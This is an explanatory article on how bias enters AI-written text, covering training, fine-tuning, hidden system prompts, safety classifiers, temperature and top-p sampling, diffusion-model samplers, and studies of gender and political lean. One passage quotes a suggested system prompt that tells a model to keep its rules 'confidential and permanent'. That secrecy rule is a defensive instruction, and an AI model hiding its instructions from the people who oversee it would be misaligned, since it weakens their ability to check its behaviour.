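# Where bias in AI-written text comes from: token sampling, prompts, fine-tuning and product layers

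## From model to reader: the steps that shape a text

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and calculates how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to write letters, summaries, stories and advice. The texts are sometimes biased towards one sex in stories about work, one party in answers about politics, or the opinion of whoever is asking.

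Bias in AI-written text often comes from the text on which a company trained the model, but any of the steps between the model and the reader can also introduce it. A rule picks the words, hidden instructions influence the choice, and the product around the model may add search results, filters and notes about the user. The reader sees only the final text.

Suppose someone types "Describe a good manager" into a chatbot and gets back a short portrait of a woman named Sarah who listens to her team and shares the credit. Several different steps in producing the text could explain why the manager is a woman.

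### The path of one request

Long before a user types anything, the provider (the company that trains the model) collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. The training algorithm processes the text in blocks. At each position, it compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its calculations) to make that token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which can only continue a text in a typical way.

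A model learns what is typical in its training text, which may not be true. As Aboulalaâ points out, nothing in the training objective refers to the world outside the text. If the text mentions male bosses more often than female ones, or praises the two in different words, the model learns that pattern whether or not it matches any workplace. Because the model represents similar contexts in similar ways, what it learned from sentences about bosses also affects sentences about team leaders that never appeared in the training text.

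A base model makes a poor assistant. Given "Describe a good manager", it may well continue with "Describe a bad manager", as an exam paper would. Fine-tuning trains the model further so that it answers instead. The provider uses example answers, human judgements about which of two answers is better, or automatic rewards, each of which further adjusts the model's existing weights. If the people who wrote the examples tended to put women in charge, or the people who compared answers preferred portraits that did, that may be why the model wrote about Sarah. Fine-tuning also trains the model to prioritise some parts of its input over others.

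After that the weights stay fixed, but the input changes from one request to the next. Before the model runs, the product's software assembles this input, which usually starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally cannot see and that the model has been trained to prioritize. The provider may write one, and so may the operator, the company or person who builds a product on the model and sets its instructions. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both. The software may then add memory, which is information kept from earlier conversations, and pages it has just retrieved from the web. The user's four words come last.

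*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example in which the system prompt specifies healthy recipes, and a user who asks what to cook gets a healthy dish without having mentioned health. Similarly, an operator that sells management courses to hospitals could add a line stating that the user is a head nurse. The good manager in the answer would then probably work on a ward, and quite possibly be a woman.

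Before any token is selected, the model uses this whole input to calculate the next-token distribution, the probabilities of every token that could come next. Suppose the answer so far reads "A good manager listens. When a deadline slips,". The tokens for "she", "he", "they" and "the" each have some probability. So does every other token in the vocabulary, but most of those probabilities are close to zero.

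The sampler chooses each token. Aboulalaâ divides this into two operations that most accounts treat as one. The sampler first transforms the distribution, then draws one token from it. The best-known transformation is temperature, a single number in the probability formula. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. Another transformation, truncation, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The drawn token joins the input, the model calculates a new distribution, and the cycle repeats, a few hundred times for a short portrait. Early draws therefore constrain later ones. For example, once "she" appears in the text, "her team" becomes far more probable than "his team". Many current models also generate a stretch of reasoning in the same way before the answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the input for all later tokens.

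The product built around a model can also affect which text the reader sees. When Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put separate AI systems called classifiers around the model. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or aimed at copying the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer instead, and the product notifies the user. According to Anthropic, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. In a later account of its biology safeguards, Anthropic describes classifiers that check the request as well as the output. A question about managers is unlikely to trigger one, but a single chat window can show text from two different models.

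Selection and display come last. A product may generate several answers and show only one. It may also hide the reasoning, attach links or cut the text short. These steps are part of the product layer, which includes everything between the model and the reader except the weights, the sampler and the user's prompt. System prompts, memory and search are also part of this layer, although they act before the first token.

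### Who controls each step, and who can see it

| Step | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | Provider | Provider; outsiders can examine the weights if the provider releases them, but seldom the training text |
| Fine-tuning | Provider, or anyone who trains released weights further | Mostly whoever did the training |
| System prompt | Provider and operator, each for its own part | Each party its own part; the user usually neither |
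| Memory and retrieved pages | Provider's or operator's software, drawing on the user's history and the web | The user in part, where the product shows saved notes or links |
| User's message | User | User, and the companies that process it |
| Next-token distribution | Nobody directly; it follows from weights and input | Provider; developers in part, where the provider returns probabilities |
| Sampler | Provider, or the developer where the provider allows it | Whoever sets it |
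| Filters, selection, display | Provider or operator | The user sees the result and sometimes a notice |

The system prompt is the row with the largest gap between who can see a step and who can control it. Neumann and colleagues describe a fixed order of priority, with the provider's instructions above those of the operator (whom they call the deployer) and the operator's above the user's. Each party sees only what it wrote, so there may be nobody in the chain who is well placed to know all the instructions behind an answer. Asking the chatbot is not a reliable way to find out. Neumann and colleagues cite a system prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggested to operators, which says the model should decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

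Some providers have made this layer slightly more transparent. In March 2026 OpenAI described its order of priority, the Chain of Command, and repeated a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The commitment does not cover unintended effects or operators who build on OpenAI's models. Anthropic publishes a system prompt for its Claude apps, but according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published prompt for current models is only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

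According to the same page, Anthropic's updates to the app's system prompt do not apply to its API, the programming access through which developers and most researchers send prompts to a model. This matters for studying bias because a researcher who sends "Describe a good manager" through the API and a user who types the same words into the chat website or app are giving the model different inputs, even if they picked the same model.

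Providers have been taking more control of the sampler, though developers can still set the temperature for many models. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature and the two common truncation settings for Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's cloud service, the earlier Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1 or no temperature setting, and allows almost no truncation, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page. OpenAI has made a similar change. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.1 because the model supports only the default of 1. An operator who wants more uniform portraits from such a model has to get them through the prompt.

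### Bias against a stated reference

Whether Sarah is a sign of bias depends on what we compare her with. Bias here means a systematic difference between a model's outputs and a stated reference, which can be equal treatment, the make-up of a population, or the same model under other conditions. The lean is the direction of that difference, meaning the group, option or side that the outputs favour.

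*AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing bias while a model generates text, defines bias more narrowly, as a "systematic, non-random deviation" from a reference distribution. This usefully excludes random error, but it also requires the reference to consist of intended, justified or fair responses, which builds a moral judgement into the measurement. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues that the judgement is unavoidable, since whoever picks the standard has decided what counts as good. It also cites a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82% of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of the term. The practical answer is to name the reference each time so that readers can object to it.

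Whether a set of texts counts as biased depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a model writes a thousand portraits of a good manager, and half of the managers are women. Compared with an equal split, the portraits show no bias. Compared with the American labour force, they lean towards women by about eight percentage points, because women held 41.8% of jobs in management occupations in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

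Using a narrower reference group can even reverse the direction of the lean. In the same figures, women were 8.5% of construction managers and 79.6% of human resources managers. A set of portraits in which half the managers are women would therefore have far too many women if it depicted construction managers and far too few if it depicted human resources managers, and the prompt did not specify either occupation.

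Both main references are reasonable. Someone who wants fiction to resemble the world will prefer the labour-force share. Someone who thinks that share reflects unequal chances will prefer the equal split, because they won't want a machine to reproduce the inequality in millions of texts. The word "good" makes the choice harder, since employment statistics don't measure how good managers are. Some studies use more than one reference. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), for example, compared the same generated stories with both people's stereotypes about occupations and the US labour force. Using more than one reference seems better when the purpose of the text isn't specified.

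### One answer and many answers

Nobody can read a lean off Sarah alone. A writer who tossed a fair coin for the manager's sex would produce a woman half the time, and so would a perfectly balanced model. The thing to examine is the distribution of answers, the spread that appears when the same question goes to the same system many times over. (It is a different thing from the next-token distribution, which concerns a single step inside one answer.)

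A process equally likely to portray a man or a woman would produce ten men in a row about once in a thousand tries, and one that matched women's 41.8% share of the labour force would do so about once in 220. Ten portraits can therefore reveal an extreme bias but not a moderate one. Even fifty women in a hundred portraits would be compatible with either reference by the usual statistical standard, while five hundred in a thousand would rule out the labour-force share.

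*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often an attribute such as political affiliation appears in texts about a demographic group, compares that frequency with the real share in the group, and tests whether chance could explain the gap. It also reports the size of the gap, which is necessary because with enough texts even a trivial difference passes a significance test.

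A single answer can be objectionable by itself. A portrait that includes the claim that women manage badly treats people unequally, however rarely the model produces it. Bias across many answers is easier to miss because each user typically sees only one. A thousand portraits may each be fair, warm and well written, yet all describe men, and no user would have grounds for complaint.

### When a layer counts as the source

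Calling a layer the source of a bias means that changing only that layer would change the bias. This test applies equally to a temperature setting, a round of fine-tuning or a hidden instruction.

To measure the effect of the line about the head nurse in the hospital operator's system prompt, an investigator would send "Describe a good manager" a thousand times with the line and a thousand times without it, keeping the weights, sampler and filters the same. If women make up 50% of the managers with the line and 42% without it, the line is the source of the eight-point difference. The 42% must come from the weights or from some other step that stayed the same. Whether the line made matters better or worse depends on the reference. It removed a bias measured against an equal split but introduced one measured against the labour force.

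*PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models treat requests that would shift power, compares responses to the same prompt under two conditions. It uses two scores, one that records the direction of each model's bias and one that records only its size, because opposite biases cancel in an average across models, and several strongly biased models can average to zero.

The test is harder to run on training, but it is possible where a researcher has the model from before and after fine-tuning. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) has models write life stories of fictional workers and compares the results with US labour figures. Men mostly hold some of the jobs it covers that the base model assigned to women, so a lean can exist before any fine-tuning and need not copy the labour market. The paper also counts men and women in the fine-tuning data to see whether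 the data account for the later behaviour. A match would suggest that they do, but passing the test would require changing the data, training again and finding a different lean.

Investigators have to report what they changed the layer to, since deleting a system prompt and replacing it with a neutral one are different experiments. The result holds only for the settings that stayed fixed, because layers can interact, and an instruction that changes one model's output may not change another's. A positive result does not show intent. The hospital operator may only have wanted examples its customers would recognise.

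## How token selection changes who appears in a story

The sampler is the easiest layer to test as a source of bias because researchers who control its settings can change them without retraining the model.

### What temperature and top-p do to one word

For each token in its vocabulary, a model first calculates a score called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The sampler then turns the logits into probabilities, and the temperature enters at this point. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

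p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's own next-token distribution. Temperature raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T.

Suppose a story has reached "The manager closed the door. Then", and the only possible next tokens are "he" at 60% and "she" at 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the odds become 2.25 to 1, or about 69% against 31%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, and "he" appears in every version of the story.

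| Setting | Starting from 60/40 | Starting from 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1.3 | 58/42 | 84/16 |
| T = 1 | 60/40 | 90/10 |
| T = 0.7 | 64/36 | 96/4 |
| T = 0.5 | 69/31 | 99/1 |
| Greedy decoding | 100/0 | 100/0 |

No temperature makes "she" more likely than "he". A very high temperature makes the two almost equally likely, but it also raises the probability of thousands of tokens that make no sense in the sentence. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen open models on an exam with ten answer options per question. Six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mostly because the text ran on to the length limit or never reached an answer. Default temperatures are typically between 0.6 and 1.0, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's API references both listed 1.0 in July 2026.

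Top-p, the best-known form of truncation, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, deletes the rest and rescales what remains. Suppose a story needs a pronoun for a manager, and the model gives "he" a probability of 0.60, "she" 0.32 and "they" 0.08. If p is 0.9, the sampler keeps "he" and "she", which add up to 0.92, and deletes "they". The probabilities of "he" and "she" then rise to about 0.65 and 0.35. Without truncation, about eighty of a thousand such stories would use "they" for the manager, but with top-p none would.

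Whether "they" remains an option can depend on the order in which the software applies temperature and truncation. La Rosa explains that top-p depends on the probabilities themselves, so it matters whether temperature has already changed them. If the sampler first applies a temperature of 1.3, the probabilities of the three options become roughly 0.55, 0.34 and 0.12. The first two now add up to only 0.88, so top-p keeps "they". If the sampler truncates first, as the popular program llama.cpp does by default, it removes "they" before temperature can raise its probability. The order makes no difference with top-k, another truncation rule, which keeps a fixed number of tokens.

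### From one word to a whole story

A temperature of 0.5 generally doesn't turn a model that writes 60% male managers into one that writes 69%, because the temperature formula applies to one token at a time and a story is a long sequence of tokens.

Several tokens can lead to the same kind of person, so changing the temperature can change which kind is in the majority. Suppose the model opens its story with the manager's name, and the options are "James" at 40%, "Sarah" at 25%, "Maria" at 20% and "Emma" at 15%. Women make up 60% of the managers at T = 1 and 44% at T = 0.5, and under greedy decoding every manager is James. The majority changes even though the ranking of the names stays the same, because the probability for women is split among three names that are each less likely than "James".

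Sharpening each token is also different from sharpening whole texts. Suppose a model can write only four sentences: "she smiled" with probability 35%, "she nodded" with 25%, "he nodded" with 40% and "he smiled" with zero. Greedy decoding picks "she" first, because it has a 60% probability, and then "smiled". It therefore always writes "she smiled", even though "he nodded" is the most probable complete sentence. At T = 0.5, the token-by-token sampler writes "she" in 69% of sentences, while the same sharpening applied to complete sentences would give 54%. Samplers work on tokens because no computer could list every possible story. The proportion of women in a set of stories at a given temperature therefore has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the formula alone.

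### Stories about sixty occupations

In October 2026, *Who Gets Unmasked?* by Che, Haque and colleagues compared the gender of main characters in stories generated with different samplers. The researchers used three prompts for each of 60 occupations, such as "Write a short story (about 80 words) about a mechanic," and collected 20 stories per prompt for each sampler. A larger model labelled the main character's gender, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 98.5% of the 200 stories they labelled by hand.

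The study's reference was an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024 that is now old. It wrote female protagonists in 78.6% of stories at T = 1, 79.3% at T = 0.7, 80.5% at T = 0.5 with a top-p of 0.9, and 81.7% under greedy decoding. At T = 1 without truncation, the sampler draws exactly from the model's distribution, so the 78.6% comes from the weights and the prompt. Greedy decoding, the strongest possible sharpening, added 3.1 points, but it gives only one story per prompt, so the difference amounts to about six stories out of 180.

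The average may hide larger changes within occupations. Sharpening tends to push each occupation towards its majority gender, so an increase in female nurses can offset a fall in female mechanics. Still, the weights are the first place to look for the source of this model's lean towards women.

The paper mainly studies diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in almost any order. An ordinary model generates text from left to right. A diffusion model's sampler must therefore select which blanks to fill at each step as well as which tokens to put there. Che and colleagues tested two small open diffusion models from 2025, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B.

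Before LLaDA fills in any blanks in a story about a manager, it assigns a 66% probability to the protagonist being female. But with its default sampler, it writes a female manager in 21% of stories. The weights and prompt are the same in both cases.

To get the 66% figure, the researchers ran the model once on the empty row, found the blank most likely to hold the first gendered pronoun, and compared the probabilities of the female and male forms there. To check this method, they also generated 120 stories for each of 60 prompts with a slow sampler that should sample faithfully from the model's probabilities. The two methods agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream.

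### Why LLaDA's sampler favours the majority

At each step, LLaDA's sampler draws a candidate token for every blank in the current block of 32. It then keeps the few candidates with the highest probabilities and discards the rest. Che and colleagues call this type of rule "peeking", because whether the sampler fills a blank depends on which token it has just drawn there.

Suppose "he" has a 60% probability and "she" 40% for one blank in a story. The sampler can keep only one more token in this step, and the other candidate is a "the" elsewhere in the story with a probability of 50%. If the sampler drew "he", it keeps "he", because 60% is higher than 50%. If it drew "she", it keeps "the" instead and empties the blank. In the next step it draws again for that blank and may get "he" this time.

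If a model gives "he" a 60% probability and "she" 40%, and the sampler keeps "he" every time but "she" only half the time, each round ends with "he" in 60% of cases, "she" in 20% and a new draw in the remaining 20%. After all the redraws, "he" appears in 75% of the stories, so the rule has doubled its odds. Che and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind always multiplies the odds of the more probable option by at least one, as long as the surrounding text doesn't change the probabilities. For LLaDA they estimate a factor of about 2.3, enough to turn a 40% option into a 22% one. For Dream, with a similar rule switched on, they estimate a factor of about 50, though with a wide margin of error.

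In one recorded step, the blank for which the sampler had drawn "She" ranked 25th out of 28 candidates. A one-line code change then made each blank's score the probability of its most likely token, regardless of which token the sampler had drawn, and the same blank ranked third.

A rule that helps the majority can't fully explain the manager's case, because women started with 66%. The order in which the sampler fills the blanks explains the rest. LLaDA's sampler starts with the positions where the model gives one token a very high probability, and the words it writes there tend to make a male pronoun more likely. For occupations where the initial split was close to even, the probability of a woman at the pronoun's position fell by 22 points before the first pronoun appeared, compared with 4 points when the sampler filled the blanks in random order. Once men become the majority at that position,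 the rule multiplies the odds in their favour.

To test this, the researchers stopped LLaDA just before it wrote the first gendered word and finished all the half-written stories in random order. Men were 69% of protagonists when the start had been written in LLaDA's usual order and 49% when it had been written in random order, so the lean towards men evidently comes from the words written before the first gendered one. Faster generation increased the lean. In the evenly split occupations, the male share rose from 55% when the sampler kept one token per step to 80% when it kept four. Dream leaned towards men in every order, including a random one, so writing order explains LLaDA's lean better than Dream's.

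Managers are an extreme case. Across the 60 occupations, Che and colleagues fitted a line relating the log odds in the finished stories to the initial log odds. A slope of 1 would mean that the stories follow the model's initial odds, and LLaDA's default sampler had a slope of 1.80. Without the shift towards men, that slope would turn an initial share of 80% into about 92%. With the shift included, the line gives about 60% women for an occupation that starts at 66%, far above the 21% for managers.

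The measured size of the effect also depends on the method used to label the protagonist's gender. With the larger model's labels, replacing the peeking rule with the one-line alternative lowered LLaDA's slope by 0.28. With a simple pronoun count, the reduction was 0.15, which could be due to chance. The researchers have good reason to trust the first figure more, because human readers agreed with the larger model in 72% of a sample of disputed stories and with the pronoun count in only 23%.

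The same rule narrows the range of opinions. On 250 questions from international surveys, at T = 1, peeking rules put at least 90% of the answers on one option for 14% to 16% of questions where the model itself had given no option more than 70% probability. The alternative rule did this for 2% to 3%. Another bias hardly depended on the sampler. When a text introduced someone who uses the pronoun "xe", LLaDA used other pronouns about 95% of the time, and its initial probabilities already implied a rate of 96%.

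### Why temperature does not undo it

LLaDA's rule scores each candidate token by its original probability, before temperature has changed it. This works against raising the temperature as a remedy, because the sampler draws minority tokens such as "she" more often but then discards more of them.

When Che and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3, LLaDA's slope fell from 1.81 to 0.57 with the alternative rule, passing the faithful value of 1. With the default rule, it fell only from 2.00 to 1.43. However, the alternative rule is not much use at T = 1, where its slope is right, because its stories scored 1.72 out of 5 for fluency and 87% contained stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

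Their own remedy, Fork-First Sampling, chooses the protagonist's pronoun before the sampler writes anything else. It runs the model once on the empty row, as in the 66% calculation, and draws "she", "he" or "they" at random. The draw can use the model's probabilities or a chosen target, such as an equal split between women and men. Fork-First Sampling then writes the pronoun into the blank where the protagonist's pronoun is most likely to appear and lets the normal sampler fill in the rest. The extra run adds about 2% to the computation needed for a story.

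With each model's own probabilities, the slope fell to 1.04 for LLaDA and 1.05 for Dream. With a target of equal numbers of women and men, the share of women came within 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points of half. At least 98% of stories kept the gender of the planted pronoun, and fluency improved. Stating the gender in the prompt also met the target, but the writing got worse. About 3% of LLaDA's stories then commented on the character's gender as unusual, including one about a mechanic that repeated "She was a woman mechanic."

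Fork-First Sampling does not change the model's weights. LLaDA's initial probabilities have a 0.80 correlation with the real share of women in each occupation, so a sampler that follows them faithfully will reproduce any stereotypes in the weights. The method works for choices made by a single token, such as a pronoun or an answer letter, but would need more work to handle names. An ordinary left-to-right model has no rule for choosing which position to fill next, so it does not have the equivalent fault at T = 1.

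### Temperature in other tests of bias

Several studies have repeated a bias test on ordinary models at different temperatures. Most, including Che and colleagues' study of Qwen, found small changes, but others found large ones.

*FAIRGAMER* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models play video game characters who offer discounts to, share resources with or compete against characters of different races, ages, nationalities and occupations. With DeepSeek-V3.2, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 improved the fairness score by at most about 5%, while rewording the instructions changed it by up to 10%. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranked 15 countries by how much Llama-3.3-70B favours them and found nearly the same order at every temperature. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found that the averages and spread of simulated survey answers also stayed stable across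 three settings.

Results for computer code are more mixed. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, asked models for programs that score job applicants, students and patients, and counted those that gave points for attributes such as sex or race. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, ran model-written programs on pairs of people who differed in only one such attribute, using 343 tasks and five programs per task at each temperature.

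| Study | Model and year of release | Measure | Result as temperature rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | Fairness score | Up by about 5% at most, from T = 0 to 1 |
| *LLMs Contain Multitudes* | Llama-3.3-70B, 2024 | Ranking of 15 countries | Average shift of about half a place at most |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | Biased programs | 51% at T = 0, 43% at T = 1 |
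| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 2025 | Biased programs | Between 62% and 64% throughout |
| Rabbi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 | Biased programs | 69.1% at T = 0.2, 60.6% at T = 1 |
| Rabbi and colleagues | CodeLlama-70b, 2024 | Biased programs | 65.2% at T = 0.2, 28.5% at T = 1 |
| Rabbi and colleagues | codechat-bison, 2023 | Biased programs | 19.4% at T = 0.2, 40.1% at T = 1 |
| Rabbi and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku, 2024 | Biased programs | 38.6% at T = 0.2, 44.4% at T = 0.8, 36.7% at T = 1 |

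As the temperature rose, CodeLlama became much less biased and codechat-bison became more biased, while Claude 3 Haiku was most biased at an intermediate temperature. The example of James and the three women suggests how this can happen. If a model has one very probable way of writing a biased program and many less probable ways of writing a fair one, it will repeatedly produce the biased version at a low temperature. If the single most probable program is fair, the model will rarely produce the biased ones at a low temperature. Rabbi and colleagues explain CodeLlama's results similarly, linking low temperatures to stereotyped, high-probability outputs.

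Some of the paper's figures for intermediate temperatures need caution. For Claude 3 Haiku at T = 0.6, 44.6% of programs showed bias by employment status but only 42.7% showed bias of any kind, which is impossible if both percentages refer to the same programs. The figures for codechat-bison at T = 0.4 have a similar mismatch. The contrast between CodeLlama and codechat-bison at the lowest and highest temperatures is too large for such errors to matter much.

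Nearly all the models in the table are old, and the four with the most varied results date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may not behave like CodeLlama. Outsiders often can't repeat the experiment on the newest models because some providers no longer let developers change the temperature.

A high temperature can also make a bias harder to detect without making it smaller. In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues gave models real Chinese criminal cases, changed one detail such as the defendant's sex, and compared the sentences. Across 12 models, a higher temperature made sentences less consistent and produced fewer statistically significant biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that the randomness may be masking the bias. If a model adds three months to one group's sentences, the difference is harder to find when every sentence also varies randomly by a year.

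Random answers to a political questionnaire can look like moderate views. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that random answers to the Political Compass test average out at the exact centre of its map. A temperature high enough to make all four answer options equally likely would therefore give any model a centrist score.

Missing answers are another problem. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models rated emotions numerically. The ratings hardly changed with temperature, but at high settings one model wrote at such length that it stopped giving ratings, and the researchers had to drop those rows. A comparison of the remaining answers may not hold for the missing ones.

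Temperature has the least effect when one option already has almost all the probability, a common result of fine-tuning. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 changes a 99 to 1 split only to about 97 to 3. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), Phi-3, a small model from 2024, answered survey questions in the role of people from different groups. Its answers varied less than real people's even at high temperatures.

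### Why answers differ at temperature 0

Greedy decoding has no random draw, yet the same prompt often produces different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs billions of such operations for every token.

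The same prompt can produce different text because the batch size varies. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number depends on how busy it is. The software may split up the sums differently for a small batch than for a large one, which changes the rounding and shifts the logits very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, the shift can swap them, and all the text that follows then builds on a different beginning. Thinking Machines shows that a common explanation, that parallel processors may finish in a different order each time, is mostly wrong, because repeating the same calculation on the same data gives exactly the same result.

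Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all thousand texts were the same. The new calculations were slower, and a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation.

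There is no obvious reason why rounding errors of this kind would favour men or women, but they matter for research on bias because they can decide a near-tie. If "he" and "she" are almost equally probable, a single greedy answer may depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. A researcher who sets the temperature to 0, asks once and records the answer as the model's choice cannot detect this.

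### Telling a lean from luck

Repeating a prompt helps distinguish a model's bias from chance in token sampling, but ten repetitions may be too few. Suppose a researcher asks for ten stories about a manager and seven have a male protagonist. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, in about 34% of such experiments (a two-sided p-value of 0.34). To meet the usual 5% standard, at least nine of the ten protagonists would have to be the same gender.

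If 7 out of 10 stories have a male protagonist, the true share of men could plausibly be anything from 35% to 93%. If 70 out of 100 do, the percentage is the same, but the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. A fair coin flipped 100 times would produce a result at least this lopsided less than once in ten thousand experiments.

The calculation assumes that every story is a separate draw. If a server has no rounding differences, a hundred greedy answers to the same prompt are identical and provide no more evidence than one. A hundred stories from a single prompt can establish a lean for that prompt, but another wording may produce a different lean. Che and colleagues allow for this by treating each occupation as a unit when they calculate their margins of error, so sixty stories about mechanics count as evidence about only one occupation.

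Testing many things at once can also make chance results look like biases. Hu and colleagues compared 96 variations in the details of their cases. With a significance threshold of 10%, about ten of those would look like biases even if a model's sentences were purely random. They therefore tested whether each model had more significant results than chance would produce. At temperature 0, 14 of 15 models did.

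A researcher who can see the token probabilities may be able to avoid most of the repeated sampling. Debevc and colleagues calculate a model's average score on the political questionnaire directly from the probabilities of the four answer options, which removes the random variation from sampling. For LLaDA's stories, one run of the model replaced the 11,520 runs needed to generate 120 stories for a single prompt. But that run gave a 66% probability of a female manager, while 21% of the finished stories had one.

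## Why models asked to choose at random keep choosing the same answer

At a temperature of 1 and without truncation, the sampler follows an ordinary model's probabilities exactly. Repeatedly asking for a random number therefore reveals those probabilities. The numbers will come up about equally often if the model spreads probability evenly among them, but if one number has most of the probability, even a fair draw will keep returning it.

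In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to make random choices, repeating each request 200 times at a temperature of 1. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls and never gave 85 of the hundred numbers. For a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. When the prompt ruled out 42, its most common answer was 37, in 52% of calls.

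### A 70/30 split that comes out as 100/0

Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o exact proportions to follow. One prompt told it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the proportions, it answered B in all 200. The instruction affected only which letter appeared. Another prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 every time.

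Models repeat the same answer because its logit, the score from which the sampler computes its probability, is much higher than those of the alternatives. In the 70/30 test, the logit of A was 14.75 higher than that of B. Since probabilities depend on the exponential of the logits, the odds were about 2.5 million to one. Without any instruction about proportions, the gap was 6.5, or about 665 to one, so asking for a mixture made the answers less varied.

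Sampling divides the gap between two logits by the temperature. A 70/30 split requires a gap of about 0.85 after division, the natural logarithm of 7/3, so the temperature would have to be about 17, which in practice would turn the output into nonsense. OpenAI's API allows no more than 2, at which B would still turn up only once in about 1,600 calls. Even a smaller gap, such as the 3.75 between the top two options for a 50/30/20 split, would need a temperature of about 7. For a 50/50 split no temperature is enough, because dividing a gap never reduces it to zero.

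### Measuring how far the answers are from the target

To compare models, Jang and colleagues used total-variation distance, which adds up the differences between two distributions and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In the 70/30 test, the target is 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, but the model answered A every time, so its proportions were 1.00 and 0.00. Both differences are 0.30, so the distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. This means 30 of every 100 answers would have to change from A to B to match the target. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two distributions have no answer in common.

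Most of the comparisons average this distance over five targets: an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 split and two uneven splits among five options. A model that always gave the most probable answer (or the same one of several tied answers) would score 0.54 on average. GPT-4o scored 0.52, so its answers had almost no variety.

### What fine-tuning does to the probabilities

| Model | Average distance, base model | Average distance, after fine-tuning |
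|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.24 | 0.44 |

In all four families that Jang and colleagues compared, the fine-tuned model was on average further from the targets than its base model. The base models were already poor samplers, and those of the first three families failed on both uneven five-way splits. The fine-tuned Llama, however, matched the 70/30 split almost perfectly, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.15 for its base model.

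OLMo-2's developers released a version from each training stage, so the distance can be compared across stages. It rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after training with automatic rewards for answers that software can check. According to its developers, Mistral was fine-tuned on examples without human preference judgements. It still showed a large increase, so preference training can't be the only cause.

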